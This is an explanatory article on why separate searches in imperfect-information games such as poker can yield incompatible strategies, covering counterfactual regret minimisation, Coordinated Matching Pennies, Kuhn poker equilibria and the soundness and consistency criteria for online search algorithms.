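# Why separate searches in imperfect-information games can produce incompatible strategies, and how sound search prevents it

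## Solving a hidden-information game during play

A game has perfect information if every player can see everything that has happened so far, as in chess or Go. It has imperfect information if something stays hidden, such as the opponent's cards in poker. There are two broad ways to make a computer play such games well. In offline solving, the computer works out what to do in every possible situation before play begins, then looks up the answers during play. In decision-time search, it computes what to do only when a situation arises, running a new search for each decision.

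Chess programs have searched since the 1950s, but poker programs that search with a guarantee on the result are much newer. DeepStack, the first program to beat professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em, appeared in 2017. Schmid (2021), one of its developers, writes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that researchers had long thought sound search in such games impossible. It is difficult because each search solves one piece of the game, and the solutions have to be compatible.

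The theory gives its strongest guarantees for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. Most of these guarantees don't hold when there are more players or when the payoffs don't sum to zero.

### When the game is too big to store

Offline solving is the better choice for a game that is small enough, because it gives stronger bounds on the quality of the strategy, according to Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý (2019) in *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games*. The largest success of the offline approach is two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 3.16 × 10^17 states. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), researchers essentially solved it in 2015. No-limit hold'em lets a player bet any amount up to the whole stack, and Schmid gives the size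 of the version that programs play in competitions as 6 × 10^164, which is too large to store in a table.

The older way around the problem was abstraction: merge similar hands, allow only a few bet sizes, solve the smaller game, and play its solution in the real one. This goes wrong when the opponent makes a move that the smaller game lacks. If the opponent bets 12,000 chips and the nearest bets in the smaller game are 10,000 and 15,000, the program has to treat the bet as one of those, so it misjudges how much a call costs. Schmid reports tests of a fairly simple attack, which looks only two actions ahead, against three strong programs of this type. Under the attack's two most damaging settings, the programs lost between about 2.6 and 4.7 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), compared with 0.75 for a player who folds every hand.

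Search avoids much of this by computing only for the actual cards and bet on the table, skipping the vast majority of situations, which never come up. Many strong poker programs combine the two approaches. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* describes how the developers of Libratus and Pluribus, two programs that beat top professionals, first computed a strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, which the programs then refined by search during play.

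### A three-card game

Kuhn poker is a small game that is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. The player who acts first, the opener, either bets one more chip or checks. If the opener bets, the other player, the responder, either calls by matching the chip or folds and gives up the pot. If the opener checks, the responder either checks, which ends the hand, or bets, and then the opener calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

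An information state is everything one player has seen and done so far. For example, the responder may hold the Queen and have seen the opener bet. The opener could have the Jack or the King, and the responder must act the same way in both cases because they cannot tell them apart. A strategy, or policy, gives the probability of each action at each information state, such as calling a bet one time in three with the Queen. Reach probability is the chance that play arrives at a given situation. If the opener bets a third of the time with the Jack, the probability of reaching the situation where the opener has the Jack, the responder has the Queen, and the opener has bet is 1/6 (the chance of that deal) times 1/3, or 1/18.

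A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone; in an ε-equilibrium the gain is at most ε. As part of one equilibrium in Kuhn poker, the opener bets every King and a third of the Jacks, and the responder calls a bet with every King and a third of the Queens. In a two-player zero-sum game, all of a player's equilibrium strategies guarantee at least the same average payoff, called the value of the game, against any opponent. In Kuhn poker the opener's value is a loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Exploitability is how much less than this value a fixed strategy earns on average against the opponent's best reply. If the responder follows the equilibrium except for always folding a Queen to a bet, the opener's best reply includes bluffing with every Jack, and the responder's exploitability is 1/6 of a chip per hand.

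A public state is the set of situations consistent with what both players know in common. After the opener bets, it contains all six deals, because both players saw the bet but neither saw the other's card. A subgame is the rest of the game from a public state onward, for every situation in that state. After the bet, it is the responder's choice between calling and folding with each of the three cards. A range gives, for each private holding a player could have, the probability that the player's strategy reaches a public state with that holding. In the equilibrium above, the opener's range after betting is 1 for the King, 0 for the Queen and 1/3 for the Jack.

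A counterfactual value is a player's expected payoff at an information state, weighted by the probability that the opponent's play and chance events lead there, as if the player had tried to reach it. For the responder with the Queen facing a bet, the weights are 1/6 for the opener's King and 1/18 for the opener's Jack. Calling loses two chips to the King and wins two from the Jack, so its counterfactual value is −2/6 + 2/18 = −2/9. Folding loses one chip either way, so its value is −(1/6 + 1/18), also −2/9. Because the two actions have equal value, the responder can mix them without losing value.

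### What a chess search can ignore

In chess, the subgame is the current position and everything that can follow from it. The best move depends only on this subgame, not on how the players reached the position or what they would have done in positions that can no longer occur. Each position therefore has a single value, which a search can use without considering the rest of the game.

Now suppose the responder has the Queen and faces a bet, and let p be the chance that the opener has the Jack. Calling wins 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 on average and folding loses 1, so calling is better when p is above 1/4. But the responder can't observe p. If the opener bets every King and a fraction b of the Jacks, then p = b/(1 + b), and calling is better when b is above 1/3. So the best play with the Queen depends on how the opener plays the Jack at an earlier decision.

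The opener's best strategy also depends on the responder's. Let c be the fraction of Queens with which the responder calls. An opener who bets the Jack loses two chips to the King. Against the Queen, the opener loses two if called and wins one otherwise. The average result is −1/2 − 3c/2 chips, while checking the Jack loses one chip, so bluffing is better only when c is below 1/3. The values of b and c therefore have to be found together. Šustr and colleagues note more generally that optimal strategies in distinct parts of a hidden-information game are closely interdependent, so it is hard to reason correctly about one situation without solving the whole game.

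The search must also consider cards that the searching player knows it does not hold. A responder who holds the Queen has to consider an opener with the Jack, and that opener has to allow for a responder with the King. So the search must work out what the responder would do with the King. Schmid repeats this reasoning about what each player could think the other holds until it adds no new situations, and notes that the public state is a simple way to get a set that is closed in this sense, though it is sometimes larger than necessary.

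To solve the game from a public state, a program also needs a range for each player. With these, the rest of play can be solved as an ordinary game that starts with a chance move, which deals the hidden cards in proportion to the ranges and the odds of the deal. In Texas hold'em, where each player has two private cards, a range has up to 1,326 entries. The ranges are the weak point of this method because they depend on how the players acted earlier, and the program has no access to the opponent's earlier strategy.

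 They have to come from somewhere, either from a strategy computed beforehand or from earlier searches.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The standard way to solve a hidden-information game, or a subgame with its ranges, is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Both players start with some strategy, usually equal probabilities everywhere, and the algorithm improves both over many iterations. One iteration does the following at every information state:

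1. It computes the counterfactual value of each action, given both players' current strategies.
2. It subtracts the value of the current mix of actions from the value of each action. The difference is the regret for not having played that action, and the algorithm adds it to a running total.
3. It sets the next strategy by regret matching: each action gets a probability proportional to its total regret, and actions with negative totals get zero. If no total is positive, all actions get equal probability.
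4. It adds the current strategy to a running average.

An example is the opener's decision with a Jack in Kuhn poker. In the first iteration, both players choose every action half the time. Betting the Jack then has a counterfactual value of −4/24, checking has −10/24, and the even mix has −7/24. The regret is +3/24 for betting and −3/24 for checking, so in the second iteration the opener bets every Jack. The responder's regrets have also changed, so the responder now calls with every Queen and King, and each bluff loses two chips. The total regret for checking rises by 8/24 to 5/24 while the total for betting stays at 3/24, so in the third iteration the opener bets 3/8 of the Jacks. The probability of bluffing has gone from 1/2 to 1 to 3/8 as each player reacts to the other's last strategy.

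*Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) states that in most variants of CFR the strategies of single iterations do not converge to an equilibrium. Their average does. Zinkevich and colleagues use the result that if both players' average regret is below ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. They also prove that a player's average regret after T iterations is at most Δ·|I|·√|A|/√T, where Δ is the gap between the best and worst payoffs, |I| is the number of the player's information states and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving that bound takes four times as many iterations.

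When strategies are averaged, each one's weight at an information state should be proportional to how often the player's own actions lead there under that strategy. Suppose one strategy takes each of two successive steps with probability 0.8 and another takes each with probability 0.2. They complete both steps with probabilities 0.64 and 0.04, so an even mixture should complete both with probability 0.34. Averaging the two strategies separately at each step, without these weights, gives 0.5 each time, so the result completes both with probability 0.25. Schmid calls this unweighted averaging a common mistake.

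### Sampling part of the game

Plain CFR traverses the entire game tree in every iteration. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, by Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, introduced Monte Carlo CFR (MCCFR), which samples only some of the game's possible endings each time and updates only the information states that lead to them. It divides each sampled payoff by the probability of sampling it, so the estimated values are correct on average.

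The sampled versions of CFR differ in what they sample. Chance sampling draws the cards and then examines every action of both players. External sampling draws the cards and the opponent's actions but tries every action of the player being updated. Outcome sampling plays out a single hand. In a one-card poker game with 22.4 million histories, Lanctot and colleagues measured 28 seconds for one iteration of plain CFR, 99 microseconds for external sampling and 46 microseconds for outcome sampling. The sampled versions need more iterations, but in these experiments they could still get close to equilibrium much sooner than plain CFR.

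Because the algorithm samples hands, any one estimate can be far off, and the solution it reaches in a limited time depends partly on which hands it drew.

### Correct searches and correct play

Suppose a program runs such a solver again at every decision, and each search returns probabilities for the current information state that belong to some equilibrium. In perfect-information games, a slightly stronger condition is enough: every move must agree with some subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one that is optimal from every position onward. Šustr, Schmid and colleagues (2020) prove in *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* that a program meeting this condition does at least as well against any opponent as a fixed equilibrium strategy, even if different moves come from different equilibria. All subgame-perfect equilibria assign a position the same value, so a move from any of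 them does not reduce the value the program can guarantee.

That proof requires each position to have a value of its own, which is not the case in poker. A position's value depends on the players' ranges, and therefore on what they would do at other information states. Other searches may have chosen different strategies at those states from the ones the current search assumes, so the play as a whole may not be correct even if each search returns a correct solution.

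## Why pieces of different equilibria do not fit together

Šustr and colleagues show how this happens with a very small game called Coordinated Matching Pennies, a variant of matching pennies. The first player secretly chooses heads or tails. A coin flip that both players can see then puts the second player in one of two information states, s1 or s2, where the second player also chooses heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 otherwise. The flip doesn't change the payoffs, but because of it the second player has to choose a probability of playing heads for each state, instead of a single probability as in ordinary matching pennies.

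### What a mismatch costs

Let p be the second player's chance of playing heads in s1, and q the chance in s2. The first player chooses before the flip, so either choice faces s1 half the time and s2 half the time. If the first player picks heads, the choices match with probability (p + q)/2, and the first player's average payoff is (p + q)/2 − (1 − (p + q)/2) = p + q − 1. Picking tails earns 1 − p − q, so the best reply earns |p + q − 1|. The value of the game is 0, because each player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing heads half the time. The exploitability of the second player's strategy is therefore |p + q − 1|.

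The second player is therefore safe exactly when p + q = 1. One equilibrium strategy is (1, 0), which always plays heads in s1 and tails in s2. The first player can't profit from this even though it is completely predictable, because a first player who picks heads wins every match that goes to s1 and loses every match that goes to s2. Another equilibrium strategy is (0.5, 0.5). If a program takes p from the first strategy and q from the second, it plays (1, 0.5). A first player who always picks heads then wins every time in s1 and breaks even in s2, gaining 0.5 per match on average. The strategy (0, 1) is also an equilibrium strategy, and a program that takes p from (1, 0) and q from (0, 1) always plays heads. It loses 1 in every match to a first player who also always picks heads, which is the largest loss the game allows.

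Looking at s1 alone can't reveal the mistake, because every p between 0 and 1 is part of an equilibrium strategy if q = 1 − p. Each match also visits only one of the two information states, so the program never uses both halves of its strategy in the same match.

Giving the search the correct range doesn't help either. The first player's only equilibrium strategy is to pick heads half the time. Suppose the program knows this and searches after the flip has led to s1. Heads, tails and every mixture of them earn the second player 0, so the search can return any p and be correct. If the first player picked heads more than half the time, the second player should always play tails, and if less than half the time, always heads. More than one answer is correct only when the first player picks heads exactly half the time, which an equilibrium first player will do because any other strategy loses.

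Whenever an equilibrium strategy mixes actions, the opponent's play makes those actions equally good, so the player's own payoffs don't determine the proportions. The proportions must instead leave the opponent with nothing to gain by changing strategy, and this condition constrains the player's strategy at several information states together.

In the formula, p and q are averages over matches. If each search returned pure heads or pure tails with equal probability, and the opponent couldn't predict which, the program would in effect be playing (0.5, 0.5) and would lose nothing. It loses when its searches in s1 favour one side on average and its searches in s2 don't favour the other side by the same amount.

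### Whole strategies and their parts

Combining pieces of different equilibria can fail even though equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games are usually interchangeable. Schmid proves that in these games a player's equilibrium strategies are exactly the strategies that maximize that player's worst-case payoff. Suppose one player uses a strategy from one equilibrium and the other player uses one from another. The first player's strategy guarantees at least the value of the game, and the second player's strategy prevents the first from getting more. The first player therefore gets exactly the value, and neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the new pair is also an equilibrium.

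A player can also average two equilibrium strategies by flipping a coin before the match and following the chosen one from beginning to end. Against any opponent, each strategy's average result is at least the value of the game, so the mixture's is too. Schmid notes that a game therefore has either one equilibrium or infinitely many. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, an even mixture of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.75, 0.25), which still adds up to 1.

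Both arguments rely on each strategy's guarantee, and only a complete strategy has a guarantee. If we plot the second player's strategies as points in a square, with p on one axis and q on the other, the equilibrium strategies form the diagonal line p + q = 1. Swapping one whole equilibrium strategy for another moves along this line, and averaging two of them gives a point between them on the line. But taking p from one and q from another can give any point in the square.

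With more than two players, or with payoffs that don't sum to zero, even whole strategies lack this property. Schmid points out that if players follow different equilibria in such a game, the result can be arbitrarily bad for all of them.

### The same problem without hidden information

Pieces of different equilibria can also clash when nothing is hidden. Šustr and colleagues give an example with one player, who first chooses L or R. R ends the game with a payoff of 1, while L leads to a second choice, where Y gives 1 and X gives 0. In a one-player game, an equilibrium is a strategy that the player can't improve. The strategy L, Y is an equilibrium because its payoff is 1. The strategy R, X is also an equilibrium, since its payoff is 1 too and the player never reaches the second choice, where X would be a mistake. But combining L from the first strategy with X from the second gives a payoff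 of 0.

Suppose a program takes its first move from the strategy L, Y and its second from the strategy R, X. It plays L and then X, and gets 0. Each move is part of an optimal strategy, but X is harmless only if the player chose R.

A subgame-perfect strategy must be optimal even from positions it never reaches. This rules out R, X, because X is the wrong choice after L. The remaining strategies all choose Y at the second move and can choose anything at the first. Any combination of their moves earns 1.

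Combining moves from subgame-perfect equilibria is safe in every perfect-information game, by the theorem mentioned earlier. A program that always takes its move from some subgame-perfect equilibrium can guarantee the value of whatever position it is in. The proof works backwards from the end of the game, using the value that these equilibria share at each position.

This is clearly true when the game is over. Suppose it is true for all positions at most n moves from the end, and consider a position that is n + 1 moves from the end:

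- If it is the program's turn, a move from any subgame-perfect equilibrium leads to a position with the same value, which the program can guarantee by assumption.
- If it is the opponent's turn, no move leads to a position that is worth less to the program.
- If a chance event comes next, the value of the position is the average of the values that can follow, and the program can guarantee each of those.

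So the claim also holds for this position, and repeating the step extends it back to the start of the game. The proof uses only the values, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium each move came from. A chess program that could search from its current position to the end of the game would meet the condition automatically.

This doesn't carry over to Coordinated Matching Pennies. The natural extension of the definition would require a strategy to be optimal in the subgame after each result of the flip, given the first player's range. In equilibrium that range is half heads and half tails, which makes every p optimal in s1 and every q optimal in s2. So (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all satisfy the stricter definition, and it excludes none of the incompatible equilibria.

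The proof fails at the step about the opponent's turn. In chess, the program sees the opponent's move and can answer it, so it can guarantee the value of the resulting position whatever the move was. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, if the second player always plays heads in s1, then s1 is worth 0 to the second player only if the first player picks heads half the time. A first player who knows that p + q is greater than 1 will pick heads every time, and s1 is then worth −1. The second player can't respond because the first player's choice is hidden.

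### Balance in Kuhn poker

Coordinated Matching Pennies was designed to have this problem, but Kuhn poker, which is much closer to a real card game, has it as well. In the equilibrium described earlier, the opener bets every King and a third of the Jacks. Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, showed that this is one end of a continuous family of equilibrium strategies for the opener. The opener can choose any probability γ, from 0 to 1, of betting the King. The other two probabilities follow from it:

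- The opener bets the Jack with probability α = γ/3.
- The opener always checks the Queen, and if the responder then bets, calls with probability β = (1 + γ)/3.

Each rule makes the responder indifferent at one decision. The first rule applies when the responder has the Queen and faces a bet. As calculated earlier, calling and folding are then equally good if the opener bets Jacks a third as often as Kings.

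The second rule applies to a responder who has the Jack and has seen the opener check. The opener then has either the Queen, which always checks, or the King, which checks with probability 1 − γ, so the two hands have weights 1 and 1 − γ. Checking the Jack loses one chip to either hand, for a weighted total of −1 − (1 − γ) = γ − 2. Betting it wins one chip if a Queen folds and loses two if a Queen or King calls, for a total of (1 − β) − 2β − 2(1 − γ) = 2γ − 1 − 3β. These totals are equal when β = (1 + γ)/3.

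So the right ways to play the Jack and the Queen both depend on how the opener plays the King. But the opener holds only one card per hand, so a program that runs a new search each hand never searches with two of these cards at once.

If the opener makes no obvious errors, such as folding a King, the average payoff that the opener can guarantee works out as

(α − β + min(0, γ − 3α) + min(0, 3β − 1 − γ)) / 6.

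The first minimum is what the opener loses when a responder with the Queen makes the better choice between calling and folding. The second is what the opener loses when a responder with the Jack makes the better choice between bluffing and checking. In the equilibrium family, both minimums are 0 and α − β is −1/3, which gives the known value of −1/18. The table shows what happens when the strategy for one card comes from the γ = 1 equilibrium and the rest comes from the γ = 0 equilibrium.

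| Opener's strategy | Bets the Jack | Calls with the Queen | Bets the King | Guaranteed payoff per hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with γ = 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/18 |
| Equilibrium with γ = 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | −1/18 |
| γ = 0, but the Jack from γ = 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | −3/18 |
| γ = 0, but the Queen from γ = 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | −2/18 |
| γ = 0, but the King from γ = 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | −4/18 |

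With the mismatched Jack, the opener bets only Jacks, so a responder with the Queen can call every bet and win. The mismatched King causes the largest loss. An opener who bets every King and never bets a Jack always has the Queen or the Jack after checking. A responder with the Jack then knows that the opener has the Queen and will fold it two times out of three, so the responder should always bluff. The opener loses four times as much as in equilibrium, although the play with each card comes from a correct solution.

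All members of the family give the same guarantee, but some do better than others against a weak opponent. In *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) had an opener play different members of the family while learning the habits of a fixed opponent. Strategies with γ above 0.7 typically gave better results because they tested the opponent's play more effectively. A player can therefore have good reason to choose one equilibrium over another, as long as they use the same one with every card.

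One might object that a game with a single equilibrium can't have this problem. Kuhn observes that most games, in a technical sense, have a unique solution. In his own game, among the bet sizes he considers, the opener has many equilibrium strategies only when the bet equals the ante, the chip each player puts in at the start. If the bet is slightly smaller, each player has just one equilibrium strategy.

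But this helps only a program that finds exact solutions. Suppose the bet is 0.99 chips instead of 1. No payoff changes by more than 0.01, so every strategy in the old family is still within 0.02 chips per hand of optimal, and a search that stops at that accuracy could return any of them. The opener with the mismatched Jack would still be exploitable for more than 0.09 chips per hand. So whether approximate searches fit together depends on how much the near-optimal strategies differ, and they can differ greatly even when only one strategy is exactly optimal.

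### Strategy fusion and non-locality

Researchers knew of two other difficulties with search in hidden-information games long before programs like DeepStack. Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, used the card game bridge to identify two errors, strategy fusion and non-locality, in perfect information Monte Carlo search. This method draws many possible deals of the hidden cards, solves each one as if all the cards were face up, and plays the move with the best average result. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, explain that both errors remain however many deals the program draws. The errors are related to the problem of incompatible equilibria but distinct from it.

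Strategy fusion happens when a search lets a player act differently in situations the player can't tell apart. In an example from Long and colleagues, a player can take a sure win of 1 or move to a later choice between two options. One option wins in the first of two possible worlds and the other wins in the second, and the player doesn't know which world is real. If the search solves each world with the cards face up, it always picks the winning option, so the later choice also looks like a sure win, even though the player can only guess.

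In Coordinated Matching Pennies, the same method would sample the first player's choice of heads or tails and always play the opposite. It would therefore estimate that the second player wins every match, though the game's real value is 0.

Strategy fusion doesn't always lead to a bad move. In the example, it does only because a safe alternative exists. Long and colleagues tested the method on thousands of small artificial games against an equilibrium player. The method did worst when the final choice usually decided the outcome. They suggest this is probably because the last decision always seems easy to get right with the cards face up, so the earlier ones don't seem to matter.

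In *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave define strategy fusion as occurring when a policy gives different action probabilities to two histories in the same information state. Their search keeps information hidden for the next d moves and assumes perfect information only after that. They prove that increasing d never increases the number of information states with strategy fusion, and that in a game of finite length a large enough d removes it completely. CFR avoids strategy fusion because it computes one strategy for each information state.

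Non-locality means that the value of a position can depend on parts of the game that can no longer occur, because an opponent with private information chooses where play goes. In another example from Long and colleagues, one player knows which of two worlds is real and the other doesn't. In the first world, the informed player can win immediately and will do so. If the uninformed player gets a turn, the world must be the second one, and the right move is clear. A search that considers only what can happen from this point on treats both worlds as possible and picks a move at random. It would find the right move if it had the correct range.

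Šustr and colleagues describe the clash between equilibria as similar in spirit to non-locality and attribute the need for balance in Kuhn poker to it. In both cases, the right play at one information state depends on play elsewhere. But non-locality can cause errors in a single search, while incompatible solutions require at least two searches.

Separate searches can produce incompatible strategies even when they avoid strategy fusion and non-locality, the two errors that Frank and Basin identified. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, a search in s1 can treat s1 as one information state, use the correct range for the first player, and return p = 1, which is an exact solution. A search in s2 can do the same and return q = 1. With both solutions combined, the second player loses every match to an opponent who always picks heads. Incompatibility also occurs in the one-player game with the moves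 L, R, X and Y, where neither error can arise because the player sees everything.

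## Soundness: measuring a search that can change its strategy

A program that always plays heads in Coordinated Matching Pennies has a fixed strategy, and the exploitability of that strategy is 1. A program that searches during play may have no fixed strategy. If it keeps results from earlier matches or draws new random samples, the strategy it computes at the same information state can change from one visit to the next. Exploitability is defined for a fixed strategy, so it can't be computed for such a program until someone chooses which strategy to measure.

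Researchers used to run the search once at every information state, combine the answers into a "tabularised strategy", and measure that as if it were the program's strategy. Šustr and colleagues show in *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* that a program can lose even though its tabularised strategy has an exploitability of zero. They propose a different measure, soundness, which also works for programs that change their strategy.

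### PlayCache

Their example, PlayCache, is a toy program that takes the second player's side in Coordinated Matching Pennies, where the second player wins if the choices differ. It keeps a cache, a record of its earlier answers, and follows three rules:

- If the cache is empty, it plays heads and stores heads for the current information state.
- If the cache has an answer for the current state, it plays that answer again.
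- If the cache has an answer only for the other state, it plays tails and stores tails.

If a tester queries PlayCache in s1 and then in s2, it returns heads and then tails, or (1, 0) in the earlier notation. The opposite order gives (0, 1). In both cases p + q = 1, so the exploitability is 0. But PlayCache starts its first actual match with an empty cache, so it plays heads whichever state the flip leads to, and a first player who picks heads is certain to win that match.

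After that, the first player can gain nothing more. One state has heads in the cache, and the other either has tails or will get it on the first visit, so the two states together give an equilibrium strategy. Over k matches, PlayCache's expected loss is therefore at most 1 in total, or 1/k per match.

No fixed strategy describes this behaviour, because PlayCache plays the first match as (1, 1) and all later matches as (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on the first flip. The table does not capture the first match because the tester's first query already puts an answer in the cache.

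With other programs the losses never stop. Schmid mentions one that plays rock, paper, scissors in a fixed cycle. A tester who averages its answers over many matches gets one third for each move, which is the optimal mix, but an opponent who knows the cycle wins every match.

The test can also make an unexploitable program look exploitable. Suppose a program plays (1, 0) in odd-numbered matches and (0, 1) in even-numbered ones. It follows a single equilibrium strategy throughout each match, so no opponent can exploit it. But if the tester queries s1 and then s2, and the program counts each query as a new match, it answers heads both times. The resulting table describes a program that always plays heads, which has an exploitability of 1.

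### Memory, randomness and soundness

To cover such programs, Šustr and colleagues define an online algorithm as a function that takes the current information state and the algorithm's own internal state, and returns a probability for each action and an updated internal state. The internal state is whatever the program carries over from earlier decisions, such as PlayCache's cache or a count of matches. An algorithm is stateless if the action probabilities never depend on its internal state, and stateful otherwise.

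The internal state also contains the program's randomness. A function has to return the same output for the same inputs, so the definition treats a random algorithm as if it had drawn all its random numbers before the first match and stored them. A sampling search that uses a new random seed each time might return a 90% chance of heads in s1 in one match and 20% in the next. The difference comes from the stored random numbers, so the search is stateful even if it saves nothing else between matches.

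A repeated game is a series of matches of the same game, and the program's result is its average payoff over the series. A program is (k, ε)-sound if, in every series of k or more matches, its expected average payoff against every opponent is at least what a fixed ε-equilibrium strategy would get. If this holds for series of any length, the program is ε-sound, and if ε is also 0, it is sound. A fixed ε-equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game minus ε, and the tests and bounds below all use this guarantee.

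PlayCache is only 1-sound, because it can lose 1 in the first match. It is also (100, 0.01)-sound, because that single loss averages at most 0.01 per match over 100 or more matches. For a program that plays one fixed strategy in every match, soundness equals exploitability.

A sound program doesn't have to behave like any fixed strategy. Šustr and colleagues give the example of a game in which each player picks A, B or C and every payoff is zero. A program that picks A in the first match, B in the second and C in the third is sound because no choice can lose, but no fixed strategy would produce that sequence every time.

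### The response game

To find the worst case, we need the opponent's best plan for the whole series, including plans that use early matches to bring the program into a bad internal state. Šustr and colleagues construct the k-step response game, a one-player game made up of k matches in a row. Chance events replace the program's decisions, with the probabilities that the program would use after exactly the same past. Only the opponent makes choices, so a computer can find the best total payoff by working backwards from the last match. The program is (k, ε)-sound if, for every number of matches k' from k upwards, the opponent's best total exceeds k' times the value of the game by at most k'ε.

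In the second of two matches against PlayCache, PlayCache plays heads in one state and tails in the other, whatever happened in the first match, so both choices are worth 0 to the opponent. In the first match, heads is worth 1 to the opponent and tails −1. The opponent's best total is therefore 1, or 1/2 per match. Every further match adds 0, so the best average over k matches is again 1/k.

Soundness is hard to check directly because the response game grows quickly with the number of matches. Each match against PlayCache can go four ways, since the first player has two choices and the flip has two results. The response game therefore has 4^k endings, about a million for ten matches and a trillion for twenty. PlayCache is still easy to analyse by hand because only the contents of the cache affect what happens next, but a search program that keeps its regrets from match to match can be in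 far more internal states. Soundness also has to hold for every number of matches from k upwards, and each number has its own response game. Šustr and colleagues therefore looked for properties that are easier to prove and still limit how much a program can lose.

### Three levels of consistency

They define three such properties, which compare the program's answers with ε-equilibrium strategies. The definitions have the same parts in different orders. In the table, m is any possible sequence of matches, s is any information state where the program acts in m, and σ is an ε-equilibrium strategy that gives the same probabilities as the program at s.

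| Consistency | Order of the quantifiers | Meaning | Guarantee with hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | for every m, for every s, there is a σ | Each answer belongs to some ε-equilibrium strategy | None |
| Global | for every m, there is a σ, for every s | All answers in one sequence belong to the same ε-equilibrium strategy | Average loss of at most ε plus a term that shrinks as 1/k |
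| Strong global | there is a σ, for every m, for every s | All answers in all possible sequences belong to the same ε-equilibrium strategy | ε-sound from the first match |

The program that always plays heads is locally consistent with exact equilibria, because its answer in s1 belongs to (1, 0) and its answer in s2 belongs to (0, 1). Playing longer doesn't reduce its average loss. In games without hidden information, local consistency is enough for soundness if the equilibria are subgame-perfect, by the theorem described earlier.

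That program is not globally consistent, because over two matches that visit s1 and s2 it plays heads in both, which no equilibrium strategy does. PlayCache is globally consistent. In any sequence of matches, it plays heads in the state it meets first and tails in the other, if it meets the other, and an equilibrium strategy does the same.

σ has to agree with the answers from all the matches together. Each match of Coordinated Matching Pennies visits only one of the second player's states, so a condition on one match at a time would be no stronger than local consistency, and the program that always plays heads would satisfy it.

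PlayCache lacks strong global consistency. It plays heads in s1 if the first match led there and tails in s1 if the first match led to s2, and a single strategy can't do both. Global consistency allows the matches to determine which equilibrium σ the program ends up following, and an opponent can profit before σ is settled. Strong global consistency requires the program to follow one equilibrium σ from the start, even if nobody ever wrote that strategy down. Šustr and colleagues name DeepStack and Libratus as the standard examples of strong global consistency, because both re-solve subgames in a way that keeps to one strategy.

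Šustr and colleagues show that every strongly globally consistent program is globally consistent, and every globally consistent program is locally consistent. But a program can be sound without being globally consistent. The program that alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) plays heads in s1 in one match and tails there in the next, so no single σ fits both matches, but no opponent can gain from this.

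### The bound for global consistency

For a globally consistent program, Šustr and colleagues prove that the average payoff over k matches is at least

u* − ε − |S|Δ/k,

where u* is the value of the game to the program, |S| is the number of its information states, and Δ is the gap between the best and worst payoffs.

Global consistency means that, at the start of each match, some ε-equilibrium strategy σ agrees with every answer the program has given so far. If the program followed σ for the whole match, its expected payoff would be at least u* − ε. It does play exactly like σ until it reaches an information state where it has never acted before. After that its play can differ from σ, which lowers its payoff by at most Δ. Its expected loss in the match, relative to u*, is therefore at most ε plus Δ times the probability of reaching a new state. Each time the program reaches a new state, it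 commits to an answer there, so this can happen in at most |S| matches. Over the whole series, the expected loss beyond ε per match is at most |S|Δ.

In Coordinated Matching Pennies the second player has two information states, and payoffs range from −1 to 1, so Δ is 2. With ε = 0, the total loss is at most 2 × 2 = 4, and the average loss is at most 4/k. PlayCache's average loss is 1/k, which is smaller than the bound for two reasons, each accounting for a factor of two. First, the value of the game is halfway between the best and worst payoffs, so the program can't lose more than 1 in a match. Second, only one of the two states can add to the loss, because once the program has an answer in one state, global consistency determines its answer in the other, and from then on it plays a complete equilibrium strategy.

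The loss can, however, grow with the number of states. Suppose the visible flip has 1,000 equally likely results instead of two, and the second player has one information state for each. An equilibrium strategy now needs an average chance of heads of one half across all 1,000 states. A program that plays heads in the first 500 states it meets and tails in the rest is globally consistent. A first player who always picks heads wins every match until the program has met 500 different states, which takes about 693 matches on average because some matches revisit earlier states. After that, the first player breaks even on average. The program's expected total loss is about 693, compared with a bound of 2,000.

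The loss in a match can't exceed Δ, so the bound is informative only once the number of matches exceeds the number of information states. This matters little in Kuhn poker, which is small. The opener has six information states, two for each card, and payoffs range from −2 to 2, so the bound on the total loss is 24 chips, or 0.01 chips per hand after 2,400 hands. But in a game like no-limit hold'em, nearly every hand contains situations that the program has never met before, and it could never play enough hands for the bound to be useful. Global consistency guarantees very little in large games, so a program needs something closer to strong global consistency.

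### Programs without memory

Šustr and colleagues know of no program besides PlayCache that is globally consistent but not strongly globally consistent. They find global consistency useful as a step in proofs. A stateless program that is globally consistent is also strongly globally consistent.

The proof needs only a sequence of matches that visits every information state where the program acts. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, two matches are enough. By global consistency, some ε-equilibrium strategy σ agrees with all the program's answers in this sequence. A stateless program gives the same answers in every other sequence, so σ agrees with those too. This conclusion can fail for PlayCache only because it has a memory, which lets its answers differ between sequences.

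A stateless search isn't necessarily sound, since the program that always plays heads is stateless. The theorem also doesn't apply to a search that uses a new random seed each time, because such a search is stateful. If it gives two different answers in s1, it isn't even globally consistent.

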